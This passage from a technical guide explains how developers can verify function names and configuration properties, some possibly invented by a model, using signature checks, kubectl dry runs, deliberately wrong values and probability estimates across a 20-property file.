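The first command prints `False`, because the module has no function named `dumps_sorted`. The second prints the signature, which includes `sort_keys` but not `sort_values`. Running these commands is safer than a web search, which may lead to documentation for a different version. The signature ends in the catch-all `**kw`, so an option missing from it could still be valid, and the developer has to read the documentation or try the call on a small piece of data to find out.

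For configuration files, a validator can usually answer both questions at once. `terraform validate` checks a file against the schemas of the installed providers. For Kubernetes, this command sends the file to the server without storing anything:

```
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f app.yaml
```

The server runs its normal checks on the file and returns the object it would have stored. Adding `-o yaml` prints that object, so the developer can see whether a key is missing. This is useful for custom resource types, whose rules may be looser. The server may report a more serious error without mentioning unknown fields, so it helps to repeat the dry run after each fix.

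The third question often requires the official reference, because many schemas, like the one for Docker's `restart`, do not list the permitted values.

To answer the fourth question, the developer has to run the program in a test environment and look for the effect. In the earlier example, a Compose service was meant to compress its old log files. Logging 10 MB of entries could take days, but with `max-size` temporarily set to `1k`, the files fill up in moments. If the old files come out compressed, `compress` works.

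Entering a deliberately wrong value is a quicker test for some settings. If `myapp.mail.enabled` is a true-or-false setting in a Spring Boot application, then `myapp.mail.enabled=banana` should make startup fail. If the application starts normally, it is probably not reading the property. The test doesn't work for settings that accept any text, and it shows only that the program reads the setting, not what the setting does.

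Few developers will ask all four questions about every name. When code uses common functions and will run immediately, running it is usually enough. The fourth question is most useful for security, backup, time limit or restart settings, because developers may not notice these are missing until something goes wrong.

### Twenty properties in one file

Small error rates add up in a long file. Suppose a model writes a configuration file with 20 properties, and each has a 5% chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are real is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the file has about a 64% chance of containing at least one invented property.

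Now suppose a validator catches nine in ten invented properties, and the developer replaces each one correctly. The chance that any given property is invented and still in the file falls from 5% to 0.5%:

| Checks | Invented and unnoticed, per property | At least one in the file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% |
| One that catches nine in ten | 0.5% | 10% |
| A second that catches nine in ten of the rest | 0.05% | 1% |

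The last row holds only if the second check can detect what the first one missed. Running the same validator again, or a different one that uses the same schema, would leave the risk at 10%. If the remaining inventions are in a part of the file where the schema allows any key, such as the logging options in a Compose file, the second check has to test what the program does.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that doesn't know an obscure resource may invent several of its properties, but get everything right in a file of common resources. At the same average error rate, fewer files would then contain invented properties than if errors were independent, but each affected file would contain more of them on average. A developer who finds one invented property should therefore check nearby properties more carefully.
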